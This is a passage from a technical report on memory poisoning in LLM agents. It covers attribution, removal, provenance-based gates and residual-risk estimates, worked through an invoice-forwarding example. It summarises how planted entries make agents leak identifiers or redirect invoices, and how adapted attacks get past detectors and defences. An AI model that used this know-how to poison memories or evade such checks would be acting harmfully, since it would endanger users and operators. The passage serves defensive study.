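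The test also had no control group. Memory was the cause in all 64 cases, so a method that always labeled memory as the cause would have scored 100%, even if it couldn't distinguish these failures from ones the model caused by itself. To measure that ability, the test would have had to include both kinds of failure.

The study's measure of harm is another weakness. In the main experiment, a text search found the forbidden identifier in only 19.5% of outputs, compared with 87.7% when a language model also judged whether an output contained it. Ahad and colleagues explain that outputs often conveyed the identifier without writing it out. That may be true of some outputs, but an investigator would want a person to check a sample before calling the harm confirmed.

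The 64 cases are therefore weak evidence that investigators will usually blame the model. They do show that an automated tool can give a confident wrong answer, so an operator who uses such a tool should check that "memory" and "unclear" are among its possible answers.

### The indistinguishability theorem

Ahad and colleagues also argue that the error is unavoidable. Their theorem states that when an agent's shared memory contains a poisoned entry, exactly the same session logs could have come from an agent with clean memory and a misaligned model, meaning one that itself tends to produce the harmful output. They conclude that no audit of the model can distinguish the two cases, whether it uses adversarial testing, analysis of the model's internal activations or retraining.

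This is correct if the logs contain only queries and outputs. The poisoned agent f produces its output from the query q and the entries retrieved from the store M. Now imagine a second agent g whose store lacks m\*, but whose model gives each possible output with the same probability:

g(q, R(q, M \ {m\*})) has the same distribution as f(q, R(q, M))

The theory does not rule out such a model. If an investigator has only q and y, the two agents' logs look the same no matter how many sessions there are.

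The paper's proof is about richer logs, and it fails because the two logs it compares contain different text. The paper defines a session log as including the retrieved entries, so m\* appears in the poisoned agent's log and can't appear in the clean agent's. The proof replaces m\* with harmless filler in the clean agent's log. It then concludes that no field distinguishes the two logs, because m\* reads like a policy and every classifier rates it safe. But the logged text still differs, since only the poisoned agent's log contains a policy that requires customer numbers in reports.

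The proof also assumes that the system would retrieve the filler in place of m\* because their vectors have the same length. But similarity search depends on how close a stored vector is to the query vector, and two vectors of equal length can point in very different directions.

A log that records retrieved entries therefore rules out a clean memory, at least for that session. It doesn't establish the cause, because a model that would have acted the same way without m\* can produce an identical log, including m\*. The five excluded policies are examples of this.

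Replay can separate these possibilities if the investigator also includes a run with no memories at all:

| Cause | Harm with all entries | Harm without m\* | Harm with no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| m\* alone | Frequent | Rare | Rare |
| m\* or another entry, each sufficient | Frequent | Frequent | Rare |
| The model itself | Frequent | Frequent | Frequent |

The theorem's claim about audits of the model is also too strong. One such audit is to test the model with an empty memory, where a misaligned model would still cause harm and a sound one would not. Ahad and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured each model with and without the false policies. The difference was large for every model, so an audit of this kind would detect it.

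The warning is still useful for an audit that leaves the poisoned memory store connected. Testers will be able to provoke the harm through the live system and may have no reason to suspect memory. They should repeat the tests with an empty store before the operator pays for retraining.

If the provider has retired the model and nobody kept the retrieved entries, the investigator is back in the situation where the theorem holds.

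Sometimes the memory entry and the model both contribute to an incident. Suppose one model follows memory entry m412 and another asks the user before sending invoices to a new address. Either removing m412 or using the more careful model would have prevented the second email, and the operator may want to do both.

### Mistake or attack

Replay gives the same result for a false entry whether an attacker planted it or it arose by accident. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator has to compare the entry with its source and find out whether the source was true. The table shows five versions of the invoice incident.

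| What happened | What the source shows | Second email in a replay without the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The user typed the wrong billing address | Stops |
| Outdated fact | The client did use this billing desk until February | Stops |
| Faulty summary | An email asked for one invoice to go to the address, and the memory manager saved a standing preference | Stops |
| Attack | An outsider's email falsely claimed that the user wanted all invoices forwarded | Stops |
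| Model misbehaviour | No entry or message asks for forwarding | Continues |

The easiest check is to ask the user whether they wanted the forwarding. Their answer shows whether the entry is false, although users forget preferences they have stated. If the user says no, the investigator can look for the mistake in the source.

A faulty summary is fairly easy to recognise if the source text still exists, because the entry contains a claim that the source doesn't support. The survey by Wang and colleagues treats this as a separate category of error. Finding such an error doesn't fully establish intent, since the sender of a vague email may have been careless or may have hoped it would be misread. But if the email is an ordinary request from a real client, a fault in the memory manager is more likely. The operator should then look for other preferences that the manager saved in the same way.

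Investigators need to check dates to distinguish outdated entries from poisoned ones. An entry that was true when the agent wrote it is not poisoning, even if following it now sends documents to the wrong company. An investigator who checks only whether an address is valid today could mistake a former client's billing address for an attacker's.

An anomaly score can't establish whether an entry was poisoned. Tan and colleagues suggest treating an entry as suspicious if its contradiction score is more than two standard deviations above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of entries exceed that limit by chance, or roughly five in a store of 200. MemAudit's combined ranking has the same problem, because some entries will rank highest even if nobody has poisoned the store.

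An entry's content is sometimes good evidence of intent. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, one kind of planted record contained an instruction for the agent to shift its answer labels whenever a question mentioned food, and it is hard to think of an honest reason to store that instruction. The other kind steered toothbrush purchases towards one brand, which many users might really prefer. Entry m412 is more like the toothbrush example, because companies do ask for invoice copies to be sent to a billing service.

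For an entry like this, evidence from outside the agent is usually more informative. The investigator can check whether the same message reached other customers, whether it contained text hidden from human readers, and whether anyone at the client recognises the address. A message with hidden instructions that also reached twenty other companies would be strong evidence of an attack, but a single email from a known supplier with no hidden text would not be.

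Honest errors may also be much more common than attacks, which affects how to read the evidence. Suppose that out of 100 false entries that changed an agent's behaviour, 95 arose honestly and 5 came from attackers. If all of the planted entries came from outside messages, and so did 10% of the honest ones, then learning that an entry came from outside raises the probability of an attack from 5% to only

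5 / (5 + 9.5) ≈ 34%

These numbers are invented, and the true shares will vary between agents. But they illustrate why an investigator who finds that a false entry from an outside email changed an agent's action cannot yet call the incident an attack.

### Who planted the entry

An agent's own logs rarely contain enough to identify a person. The provenance record for m412 leads to message 31, and the mail server's check may confirm that the message came from the sender's domain. An attacker who had broken into a supplier's mailbox would pass the same check, so at this stage the investigator can name the account but not the person who used it.

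The next steps are the same as in an ordinary fraud investigation. The supplier can check its login records for 2 March, and the mail provider may know who registered the outside address. If a client paid a forged invoice, the bank has the details of the receiving account. Some of these records are available only to the police or through a court. For a false policy in a shared document store, the upload system's access log is the best place to start.

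Knowing who benefited from a memory entry can suggest who planted it, but it is weak proof. If an entry tells an assistant to prefer a certain company, that company is an obvious suspect, but a marketing agency might have planted the entry without the company's knowledge. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found are easier to attribute because companies had published many of them on their own websites, but some owners may have installed a ready-made tool without reading the prompt it created. The link shows whose website delivered the instruction, but investigators need further evidence to establish what the owner knew.

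Naming a culprit also combines several uncertain findings. Suppose the investigator is 95% sure that m412 came from message 31. Given that, they are 95% sure that it changed the action, then 80% sure that the sender meant it to, and then 70% sure that the supplier's employee was the sender. The probability that the whole account is true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 51%

Each part of the accusation sounds fairly convincing, but the accusation as a whole is only slightly more likely than not to be true. An operator can still act on the stronger parts, for example by removing the entry and warning the supplier that someone may have used its mailbox.

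### What a clean search shows

Finding no poison in an agent's memory is evidence that there was none only to the extent that the search could have found it.

A search of the current store can miss an entry that did harm earlier. If the memory manager had merged or deleted m412 on 15 April, a search on 20 April would find nothing, even though the agent had used the entry on 13 April. The investigator would need a copy of the store from 13 April or a log of what was in the prompt. Without either, the investigator can conclude very little about the incident from a search that finds nothing.

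Similarly, a tool-call log with no memory lookup before the second email rules out memory as a cause only if the system records every memory read, a property Leong calls retrieval observability.

Limiting a search by creation date is also risky. Yang and colleagues point out that poison can spread into harmless older entries when the memory system rewrites them, so an entry created in January could contain poison from the email of 2 March. The search should therefore cover every entry that the software has created or changed since the attack.

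Searching the memory store for particular words can also miss false policies. Ten of those that Ahad and colleagues tested never name the identifier they lead agents to disclose, so a search for "customer number" or "patient number" would not have found them. These ten still raised the share of outputs containing the identifier by 50 percentage points on average.

The value of a clean result can be put into a formula. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the store contains poison, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search raises no false alarms, then after a clean result the probability is

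p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 50% and a search finds nothing. If the search would find 90% of such entries, the probability falls to 9%. If it would find only 10%, the probability falls to 47%, and if it couldn't find the entry at all, the probability stays at 50%. The classifier AprielGuard flagged none of the 70 false policies, so a search that relies on it may barely lower the probability for entries of that kind.

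It therefore matters whether an investigator who reports finding no poisoned entry also says what the records could have shown. The result is a real finding if the records would probably have shown such an entry, but it mostly describes the records if the system did not log retrievals. Tan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, that an audit can't repair failures nobody has noticed.

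Testing the agent's behaviour gives some further evidence. After removing m412 and m430, the operator could rerun the invoice task 60 times. If the agent never sends the second email, the true rate of that behaviour on this task is probably below 5%, by the 3/n rule. But this result covers only the tested task. An entry about bank details might have no effect until the user asks to pay a supplier.

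The operator can also estimate d directly by adding harmless test entries to a copy of the store and running the same search on it. If the search finds 18 of 20, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%. The person running the search should not know what the test entries contain, and some of those entries should read like ordinary preferences. The estimate will still be too high if an attacker used a kind of entry the testers didn't think of.

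## Why finding poison afterwards does not prevent the harm

An investigation starts when somebody notices that something is wrong. In the invoice case, that was on 20 April, a week after the agent had sent an invoice to an outside address. Replay and provenance can then identify m412 and help the operator protect later invoices, but they can't bring back the one already sent.

Provenance records are more useful if software checks them before the agent acts. Tests of such checks are promising but small, and the checks are hard to apply to an assistant that gets many of its useful facts from outside email.

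### Seven weeks from write to removal

| Date | Days since the write | Event | What the operator could still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 0 | The memory manager stores m412 | All harm |
| 19 March | 17 | The memory manager links m412 to m97 | All harm |
| 13 April | 42 | The agent sends the second email and saves m430 | Later harm |
| 20 April | 49 | The user notices, and the operator deletes m412 | Later harm, if no copy remains |

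The operator could have prevented all harm by removing m412 during a 42-day window, but replay was no use then because there was no incident to replay. Holding outgoing invoices for a day wouldn't have helped either, since the user took a week to notice the second email.

The poison may remain after the 49-day dwell time of m412. If the operator deletes only m412 and the user sends invoices monthly, the agent could retrieve m430 in May and forward the next invoice.

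Many incidents would take longer to notice. Suppose each misdirected invoice has an independent 5% chance of being noticed. The agent would then send an average of 1/0.05 = 20 invoices before anyone noticed, which would take 20 months at one invoice a month. If the harm leaves no visible sign, for example because the agent recommends a slightly worse supplier each time, an investigation may never start.

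An entry that causes harm in only one run out of twenty is also hard to confirm by replay, yet that one run may leak the only file the attacker wanted.

### How quickly false policies take effect

Ahad and colleagues ran 14 of their most effective false policies with each of four models, which gives 56 entry-model pairs. They measured the harm at sessions 0, 5, 10 and 20 to see how it develops.

Their safety measure compares the share of outputs without the forbidden identifier at session T with the share at session 0. If A(T) is the share of outputs that contain the identifier, then

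SDR(T) = (1 − A(T)) / (1 − A(0))

The Safety Degradation Ratio (SDR) equals 1 if nothing has changed since session 0, and 0 if every output contains the identifier. For example, if a third of outputs were safe at session 0 and 6% are safe later, SDR is 0.18.

| Session | SDR with a false policy | SDR with clean memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.185 | about 1.13 |
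| 20 | 0.193 | about 1.14 |

Safety fell to 19.3% of its starting level by session 5 and was the same at session 20. When the memory was clean, safety rose slightly, so ordinary use doesn't explain the fall. In 36 of the 56 pairs, every output contained the identifier by session 5.

Ahad and colleagues conclude that defenders have fewer than five sessions before the full effect. But there is already harm at session 0, because they chose these 14 policies partly for raising the share of harmful outputs by at least 50 percentage points in that session. The fall to 19.3% was in addition to that increase. They also took no measurements between sessions 0 and 5, so the full effect may have come after a single session.

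The strongest policies can leave SDR undefined, because its denominator is zero if every output already contains the identifier at session 0. With gpt-oss-20b, about a third of the effective policies in the main experiment immediately raised the share of harmful outputs from 0% to 100%. Some of the 56 pairs therefore probably had this problem, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled them. The absolute difference is easier to interpret. At session 20, the share of harmful outputs was on average 70 percentage points higher with a false policy than with clean memory, across 55 pairs after the researchers excluded one outlier.

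The time five sessions give an operator depends on how often the agent runs. Five sessions take over a year for an agent that writes quarterly board reports, and a careful reader might catch the first bad report. A customer-service agent may complete five sessions in a few minutes.

### Deleting the entry and its copies

Deletion usually works if someone knows which entry to delete and no copies exist. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of memory attacks, deleted the known poisoned entry, which a real operator would first have to find, and then reran the retrieval and the task. More than 90% of the poisoned responses became clean at each difficulty level from L1 to L3.

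*MemSecBench* (2026), which covers 310 cases and 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and language model, also checked whether harmless memories survived repair. On average, the attack had its intended external effect in 50.3% of cases. In the repair tests, harmless memories often disappeared along with the poison, and keeping them was the main difficulty. An agent repaired this way is safer but loses information its user wanted it to keep.

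Yang and colleagues found that poison can spread into new entries, which makes it harder to remove. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other places where its influence can persist, including summaries, search indices, caches, saved skills, permissions and files shared with other systems. The survey notes that recovery covers only the copies someone has found, so it recommends recording what the operator checked, what lies outside the operator's control, and whether the original incident can still happen.

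In such a record for the invoice case, the operator might write that they deleted m412 and m430, checked the user's contacts, and could not check the client's systems. They would then rerun the invoice task to test whether the forwarding still occurs.

Operators can also delete entries by source. *memorywire* (2026), a draft common format for memory operations, comes with a recovery tool that removes all entries from sources the operator doesn't trust. It then quarantines entries from trusted sources if they read like commands. The operator can preview the changes and, by default, restore deleted entries, which is useful because some will turn out to be genuine.

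With a full provenance record, this tool would remove m412 because it came from an external source, but for the same reason it would also remove every deadline and supplier address the agent had learned from email. If the source field contained only "session 118", the tool could leave m412 in the store, because the entry reads like a preference and not a command.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

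Rolling the whole store back to an earlier copy removes even unidentified poison, as long as the copy predates it. Tan and colleagues recommend this when so much of the store is poisoned that their audit fails. But the operator has to know when the poison entered, and the first visible harm is a poor guide to that date. An operator who assumed that the problem began on 13 April and restored the copy from 12 April would bring m412 back.

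If the operator keeps snapshots for only 30 days, the oldest one available on 20 April dates from 21 March and already contains m412. If daily snapshots go back far enough and the operator knows what to look for, they can find the last clean one by repeatedly checking the middle snapshot and discarding half of the range, which takes about six checks for 50 snapshots.

Restoring the copy from 1 March would also remove seven weeks of genuine entries. At six to twelve entries a day, the rate in trackr.live's example, that is roughly 300 to 600 entries. If a log of retrievals shows that only session 164 received m412, the operator can put back most of the later entries and review those from sessions 118 and 164 by hand.

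| Method | What the operator needs to know | What the user loses | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete m412 | Which entry is poisoned | Nothing else | m430 and other copies |
| Delete m412 and everything derived from it | Links between entries | Genuine entries with the same parent | Copies without a recorded link |
| Delete all entries from outside sources | Where each entry came from | Useful facts from emails and documents | Poison with an internal label |
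| Restore a snapshot | When the first poisoned write occurred | Genuine entries since then | Changes outside the store, such as a saved contact |

None of these methods undoes an action outside the store. The outside party still has the invoice after a perfect rollback.

There is little evidence on how well clean-up works in practice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found no work that formally defines how a deletion should carry through to dependent entries, summaries and later actions. It also found no targets for how quickly an agent should recover or how much recent memory it may lose, and no long-term study of a system in production.

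### Checking the source before the action

Much of this difficulty comes from checking provenance too late. The record an investigator uses on 20 April to trace m412 to message 31 already existed on 13 April, and software could have checked it before sending the email.

Information-flow control is a systematic way to do this. Each piece of data carries a label showing how trusted its source is. Anything the agent derives from the data inherits the label, and a policy sets the trust level that each sensitive action requires. Ordinary code makes the final check, so persuasive wording in an email can't override the rule.

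On 13 April, the agent proposes two emails. The first is to the client identified in the user's request, whose address is in the user's contacts. The second is to an address from m412, which is labelled "external". If the policy requires confirmation for recipients taken from external data, the software sends the first email and holds the second. Unlike the classifiers that approved similar entries, it doesn't have to recognise that m412 is false.

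FIDES applies this approach within a session, but its labels were lost by the next session in 101 of the 110 cases that Ahad and colleagues tested.

### Labels that outlast the session

Ahad and colleagues also tested memory-persistent information-flow control (MP-IFC), a version that saves the labels with the entries. They ran 22 false policies on five models.

| Attacks blocked | FIDES | MP-IFC |
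|---|---|---|
| In the session that first read the document | 108 of 110 | 108 of 110 |
| In the next session | 9 of 110 | 107 of 110 |
| In the next session, without the nine cases where the attack did no harm anyway | 0 of 101 | 98 of 101 |

The two methods performed equally well in the first session, so the large difference between them in the next session is good evidence that labels need to persist. It is much less certain how far the result of 107 out of 110 would apply to other attacks.

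One reason is that MP-IFC doesn't check actions. When the system retrieves an external document, it uses a text pattern to remove phrases that instruct the agent to include a certain field or identifier. This suits the study's policies, which were about identifiers in reports. The pattern would not match m412, and Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could reword an instruction to evade it.

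MP-IFC had mixed results in a separate test, even against the study's own attacks. It blocked all 24 financial attacks. On health records, it blocked seven of seven with Llama-3.1-8B and six of eight with OLMo-2-7B, but only one of eight with Mistral-7B and none of eight with gpt-oss-20b. The researchers think the last two models inferred the identifiers from medical vocabulary in earlier reports, which they attribute to the models' high parameter counts. But Mistral-7B is smaller than Llama-3.1-8B, so parameter count can't be the whole explanation.

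The labels remained intact even in these failures, so the weak point was the step that acted on them. A stricter system could refuse to let any external document set a reporting rule, but it would then need a way to recognise the company's genuine policies.

### Tracking influence with MemLineage

*MemLineage* describes a fuller design that signs every memory entry, records it in an append-only log and links it to the material the agent had in context when it wrote the entry. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log with the entry's ID and the reason, so nobody can remove an entry without leaving a record.

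Each entry has a trust level from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and each link has a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. The new entry c takes the riskiest level among its parents p whose links are stronger than a threshold τ:

trust(c) = maximum of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

If message 31 is labeled external and its link to m412 has a weight of 0.9, m412 is labeled external too. m430 also gets the label if its link to m412 is strong enough. Before a sensitive tool call, a gate checks the labels of the memories behind the call's arguments. It can allow the call, refuse it, prompt the user, remove the untrusted memories and let the agent try again, or replace an untrusted value with one from a trusted source.

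The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Test | No defence | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent, three kinds of attack | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, hostile document summarised into memory | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, same task | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Banking tasks, ordinary agent | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Banking tasks, agent told to trust tool output | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

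Signatures alone stopped only one of the three scripted attacks, because in the other two the agent itself had signed the poisoned entry. The scripted results show that the rules work as designed, but they don't measure how often the rules would work on real incidents. The tests with live models are more realistic but very small. Zero successes in 20 is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to 16%, and the interval for the undefended rate of 25% runs from 11% to 47%. The banking tasks come from AgentDojo, a benchmark whose attacks take place within one session, so they test the gate but not the memory.

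The main weakness is that the gate trusts any entry for which it finds no strong link to a risky source. An entry whose parent the software failed to record therefore counts as trusted. The same can happen after repeated rewriting. In one simulated case, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

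With a threshold of 0.3, an entry loses its external label at the fifth rewrite. A lower threshold keeps the label longer but also labels more harmless entries as external.

A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on a memory with no recorded parents. This closes the first gap, but it also blocks those that rely on the user's direct instructions, which have no parents either. The user would have to confirm these instructions again when the agent acts.

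### What prevention costs

Checking labels takes very little computing time. MemLineage takes about 0.2 milliseconds to write an entry and 0.7 milliseconds to verify eight retrieved ones, although using a language model to estimate the link weights adds a model call to every write. Blocked tasks and questions to the user are bigger drawbacks.

Many useful facts come from untrusted sources. A client's new billing address usually arrives by email, just as the attacker's did, so both get the same label. Blocking only sensitive uses helps a lot, because the agent can still use an external memory to answer a question or draft a letter. Checking each argument separately also helps. *MemLineage* includes 13 scripted tasks that mix trusted and untrusted information. The agent completed none of them with a gate that blocked actions whenever the prompt contained untrusted material. A gate that checked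 individual arguments blocked all 13 hostile values and let the agent complete nine tasks.

Those nine depended on having a trusted source for the correct value, such as a genuine bill. In the banking tests, the benchmark supplied this information. An operator would have to connect the agent to a verified contact list or an accounting system and decide which of them is sufficient to authorise a payment. For a new supplier, there may be no trusted source yet.

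The memory manager also has to preserve labels when it merges entries. Suppose it combines m97 and m412 into one entry about invoice preferences. If the new entry inherits the external label, the agent can still apply the format but has to ask about the recipient, which is a minor inconvenience. If the manager labels the new entry internal, the gate allows the forwarding.

A gate also covers only the actions on its list. The false policies that Ahad and colleagues tested did harm through the text of a report, without any unusual tool call. To stop them, the operator would have to treat publishing a report as a sensitive action, and people would then have to review many ordinary reports.

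Somebody has to approve the exceptions, and the protection is only as good as that person's attention. If the gate holds 95% of attacks for approval and the approver recognises 60% of those, it prevents

0.95 × 0.60 = 57%

of them. The approver will do better with fewer questions. Leong's combined check would have raised one for 45% of legitimate outside emails. Asking only when the recipient comes from external material should reduce the number, but by how much depends on how the agent learned its contacts.

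Operators can also have the software ask the user for approval before it writes an entry to memory. On 2 March, it could have asked whether the user wanted all invoices forwarded to the new address, and the user would probably have said no. Asking about every new entry would mean six to twelve questions a day at trackr.live's rate, so it makes sense to ask only about entries that name a recipient, change a payment or grant a permission. The software still needs to ask before it acts, in case the write check missed an entry.

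The reference software for *memorywire* has an optional shortcut that allows changes without review once the reviewer has consistently approved a set number of similar ones. This would save a lot of time on formatting preferences but could be dangerous for payment details, because a user who has approved ten genuine billing addresses might never be asked to approve the eleventh.

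## How to estimate and report the residual risk

None of these safeguards stops every poisoned entry, so an operator has to estimate how much risk remains and tell customers about it. A simple formula makes the estimate easier to check, but its inputs are very uncertain. The estimate for the same assistant could range from less than one harmful action a month to more than twenty, depending on which published success rates the operator uses.

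### A simple formula

Let n be the number of hostile inputs an agent reads in a month and w the chance that it writes any one of them to memory. Let e be the chance that a written entry escapes detection, a the chance per session that the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it, and s the number of sessions before someone removes it. The expected number of harmful actions from one month's hostile inputs is

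H = n × w × e × a × s

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An assistant reads two hostile inputs a month and stores half of them. The detector misses 45% of the stored entries. The agent acts on a surviving entry in 10% of sessions, and the entry stays in memory for 40 sessions. The result is

2 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.8

| Safeguards | Calculation | Expected harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
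| None | 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 40 | 4.0 |
| Detector | 2 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 40 | 1.8 |
| Discovery after 5 sessions | 2 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.1 × 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.1 × 5 | 0.225 |

In this example, early discovery reduces the risk more than the detector does. An operator who can make only one improvement might therefore do better to have someone spend time each week reviewing new entries about payments. But this only works if the reviewer recognises the false ones.

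### Where the formula fails

The expected average of 1.8 harmful actions a month would come in clusters. Each hostile input has a 22.5% chance of leaving an undetected entry, and an entry that stays for 40 sessions will almost certainly cause harm at least once. About 61% of months would therefore bring in no poison that causes harm, and the inputs from each of the other months would lead to four or five harmful actions on average. The chance of three harmless months in a row would be about 22%, so a quarter without harm is weak evidence that the estimate is too high.

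The clusters could be larger still, because hostile inputs are often related. If one attacker sends both messages, a detector that misses the first will probably miss the second. Copies can also make s longer. In the invoice case, s has to run until someone removes both m412 and m430.

The formula also treats a and s as independent, but s depends on a if people discover poison only by noticing its effects. If users notice 5% of harmful actions, as in the earlier example of misdirected invoices, each surviving entry causes an average of 20 harmful actions, whether the agent acts on it in 10% of sessions or in 1%. At the lower rate, the average dwell time is just longer, at 2,000 sessions instead of 200. In the example, H would rise to 2 × 0.5 × 0.45 × 20 = 9. Expiry dates and regular reviews help because they can remove poisoned entries before anyone notices harm.

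The chance that an agent acts on a poisoned entry can also change over time. In longer runs with mixed tasks, Yang and colleagues found that poison affected a smaller share of tasks as more sessions passed since the attack in four of the five memory systems they tested. In the fifth, Letta, the share stayed at about 15%. A short test would therefore give a fair estimate for Letta but overstate the later risk for the others.

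Finally, H counts every harmful action equally. Suppose 95% of harmful actions are badly formatted invoices that cost €50 each to correct, and 5% are redirected payments that cost €20,000 each. The expected loss from 1.8 actions is about €1,890, nearly all of it from the payments. An approval rule that stopped every redirected payment would lower H only from 1.8 to 1.71 but cut the expected loss to about €86. It is therefore better to estimate payments, data leaks and minor errors separately.

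### Which success rates are realistic

The high success rates for MINJA, the attack through ordinary queries, came from favourable conditions. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated the attack on agents that answer questions about health records (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026). The table shows how often the attacker got the agent to return one patient's data when a user asked about another.

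| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per query | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine entries | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine entries were enough to stop most attacks, probably because two of them concerned the targeted patient and took places in the prompt that poisoned entries would otherwise have filled. When the agent retrieved more entries, the prompt had room for both. The tests in the last two rows also used four attack queries instead of two, but this change had made little difference by itself.

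The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. The study used one pair of patients, one question and two models that are now old. It describes 50 versions of the attack, but no whole number of successes out of 50 gives 6.67%. Two successes in 30 trials would give that rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 21%. The agent also compared texts by how many characters differed, so a system that searches by meaning might behave differently.

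Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a real hospital, where the system may hold millions of records. They are probably right about patients whom staff often ask about, because the number of genuine entries that resemble the question matters more than the size of the store. A new patient may have no such entries, so the result would be closer to the one for an empty memory.

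Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Luna, a 2026 model, and found that the agent carried out the attacker's aim in a smaller share of later tasks when its memory was fuller. "Tuned" means the researchers had adapted the attack text to the memory system.

| Memory system | Tasks affected, empty memory, plain attack | Tasks affected, empty memory, tuned attack | Tasks affected, about 50 earlier sessions | Runs affected at least once, about 50 earlier sessions |
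|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

The tests with earlier sessions also mixed tasks from four domains, which explains part of the fall in rates. But the rates were also lower than in mixed-task tests without earlier sessions, so the fuller memory clearly helped reduce them. Letta's rate of zero comes from 124 runs of only 31 task sequences. If only the sequences count as independent, the true share of affected runs could be as high as 9%.

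These task rates already include the cases in which the agent never stored the poison. They therefore replace w × a in the formula, and an operator who multiplied them by w again would understate the risk. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, Memora's 5.3% gives

2 × 0.45 × 0.053 × 40 ≈ 1.9

and Graphiti's 1.5% gives about 0.55.

Other published rates lead to much higher estimates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) reports tests of five agent designs with four models, in which agents stored about 98% of poisoned emails and about 60% of attacks later took effect. Using these rates for w and a would raise H to about 21. But the assistant in the paper's scenario saves every interaction, so a write rate near 100% is unsurprising. The attacker also writes each email to target a particular later request, so the 60% applies to matching requests, not to an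 average session.

An operator can correct for this by estimating how many sessions concern the subject of the poison. Pulipaka and colleagues measured retrieval and use separately for related and unrelated tasks. With GPT-5.5 as an agent, the system retrieved the poisoned entry in 96% of related tasks, and the agent followed it in 79% of cases once it was in the prompt. For unrelated tasks, both rates were 13%. If one session in ten is related, then

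a = 0.1 × 0.96 × 0.79 + 0.9 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.09

which is close to the illustrative 0.1. For m412, the related sessions are those in which the user sends an invoice. An accounts department might do this in every session and would face a much higher risk.

The chance of a write varies even more. Pulipaka and colleagues tested attacks meant to change an agent's actions on models that controlled their own memory tools. The attacks got entries written in 91.5% of attempts on GPT-5.5 and 6.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of this difference comes from the surrounding software, because GPT-5.5 stored fewer false entries when it ran in another provider's setup. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in simulation, so this success rate is not a fair estimate of w for hostile inputs in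 general.

Poison can also get into memory without the model writing it. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that outside content rarely got the coding agents Claude Code and Codex to overwrite their own memory files, but hostile text already in those files could steer both agents in current and later sessions. The paper also notes that people often copy ready-made configuration files from public repositories. If someone pastes in a hostile file, w is 1 regardless of the model, so an operator should calculate H for each route and add the results.

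### Detectors tested only on known attacks

A detector's measured miss rate applies only to attacks similar to those in the test. The 3/n rule and ordinary confidence intervals assume that future cases come from the same population as the test cases, but an attacker can study the detector and choose an attack outside that population.

Suppose a detector misses 5% of known attacks, and 30% of future attacks are of a new kind that it never catches. The overall miss rate is then

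0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1 = 33.5%

or almost seven times the tested rate. The 30% is a guess, and the true share will probably grow as attackers repeat whatever works. Without evidence about new attacks, the only safe upper limit for e is 1. The illustrative estimate then becomes a range from 1.8 to 4.0, with the upper end no better than having no detector.

Adaptive testing provides some of the missing evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested system-prompt instructions that tell an agent not to store claims from outside content. The table shows the share of 500 attempts that still put a false entry into memory.

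| Model | Original attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The same defence held on two models but mostly failed on Kimi K2.6, where it had looked effective against the original attack. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the paper reports a rise from 0.4% to 21.8% in its text, but to 25.2% in its table.

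An adaptive test doesn't give an upper limit on the risk, because a more skilled attacker might do better. The adapted attack can also be weaker than the original. Against a simpler set of instructions, it got entries written in 6.6% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 21.0% for the original. An operator should run both attacks and report the higher rate.

Gadgil and colleagues cite work by Nasr et al. in which adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time. Those defences targeted jailbreaks and prompt injection within one session, so the exact rate may not apply to memory poisoning.

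Even with a fixed set of attacks, results can depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard cases. In *MemPoison*, poison changed 55% to 67% of answers across ten undefended agents. With a defence that sanitises memory, the share was 27% overall, ranging from 8% at the easiest of three levels to 37% at the hardest. A vendor who tested mostly easy cases could truthfully report a much lower share.

### What developers disclose

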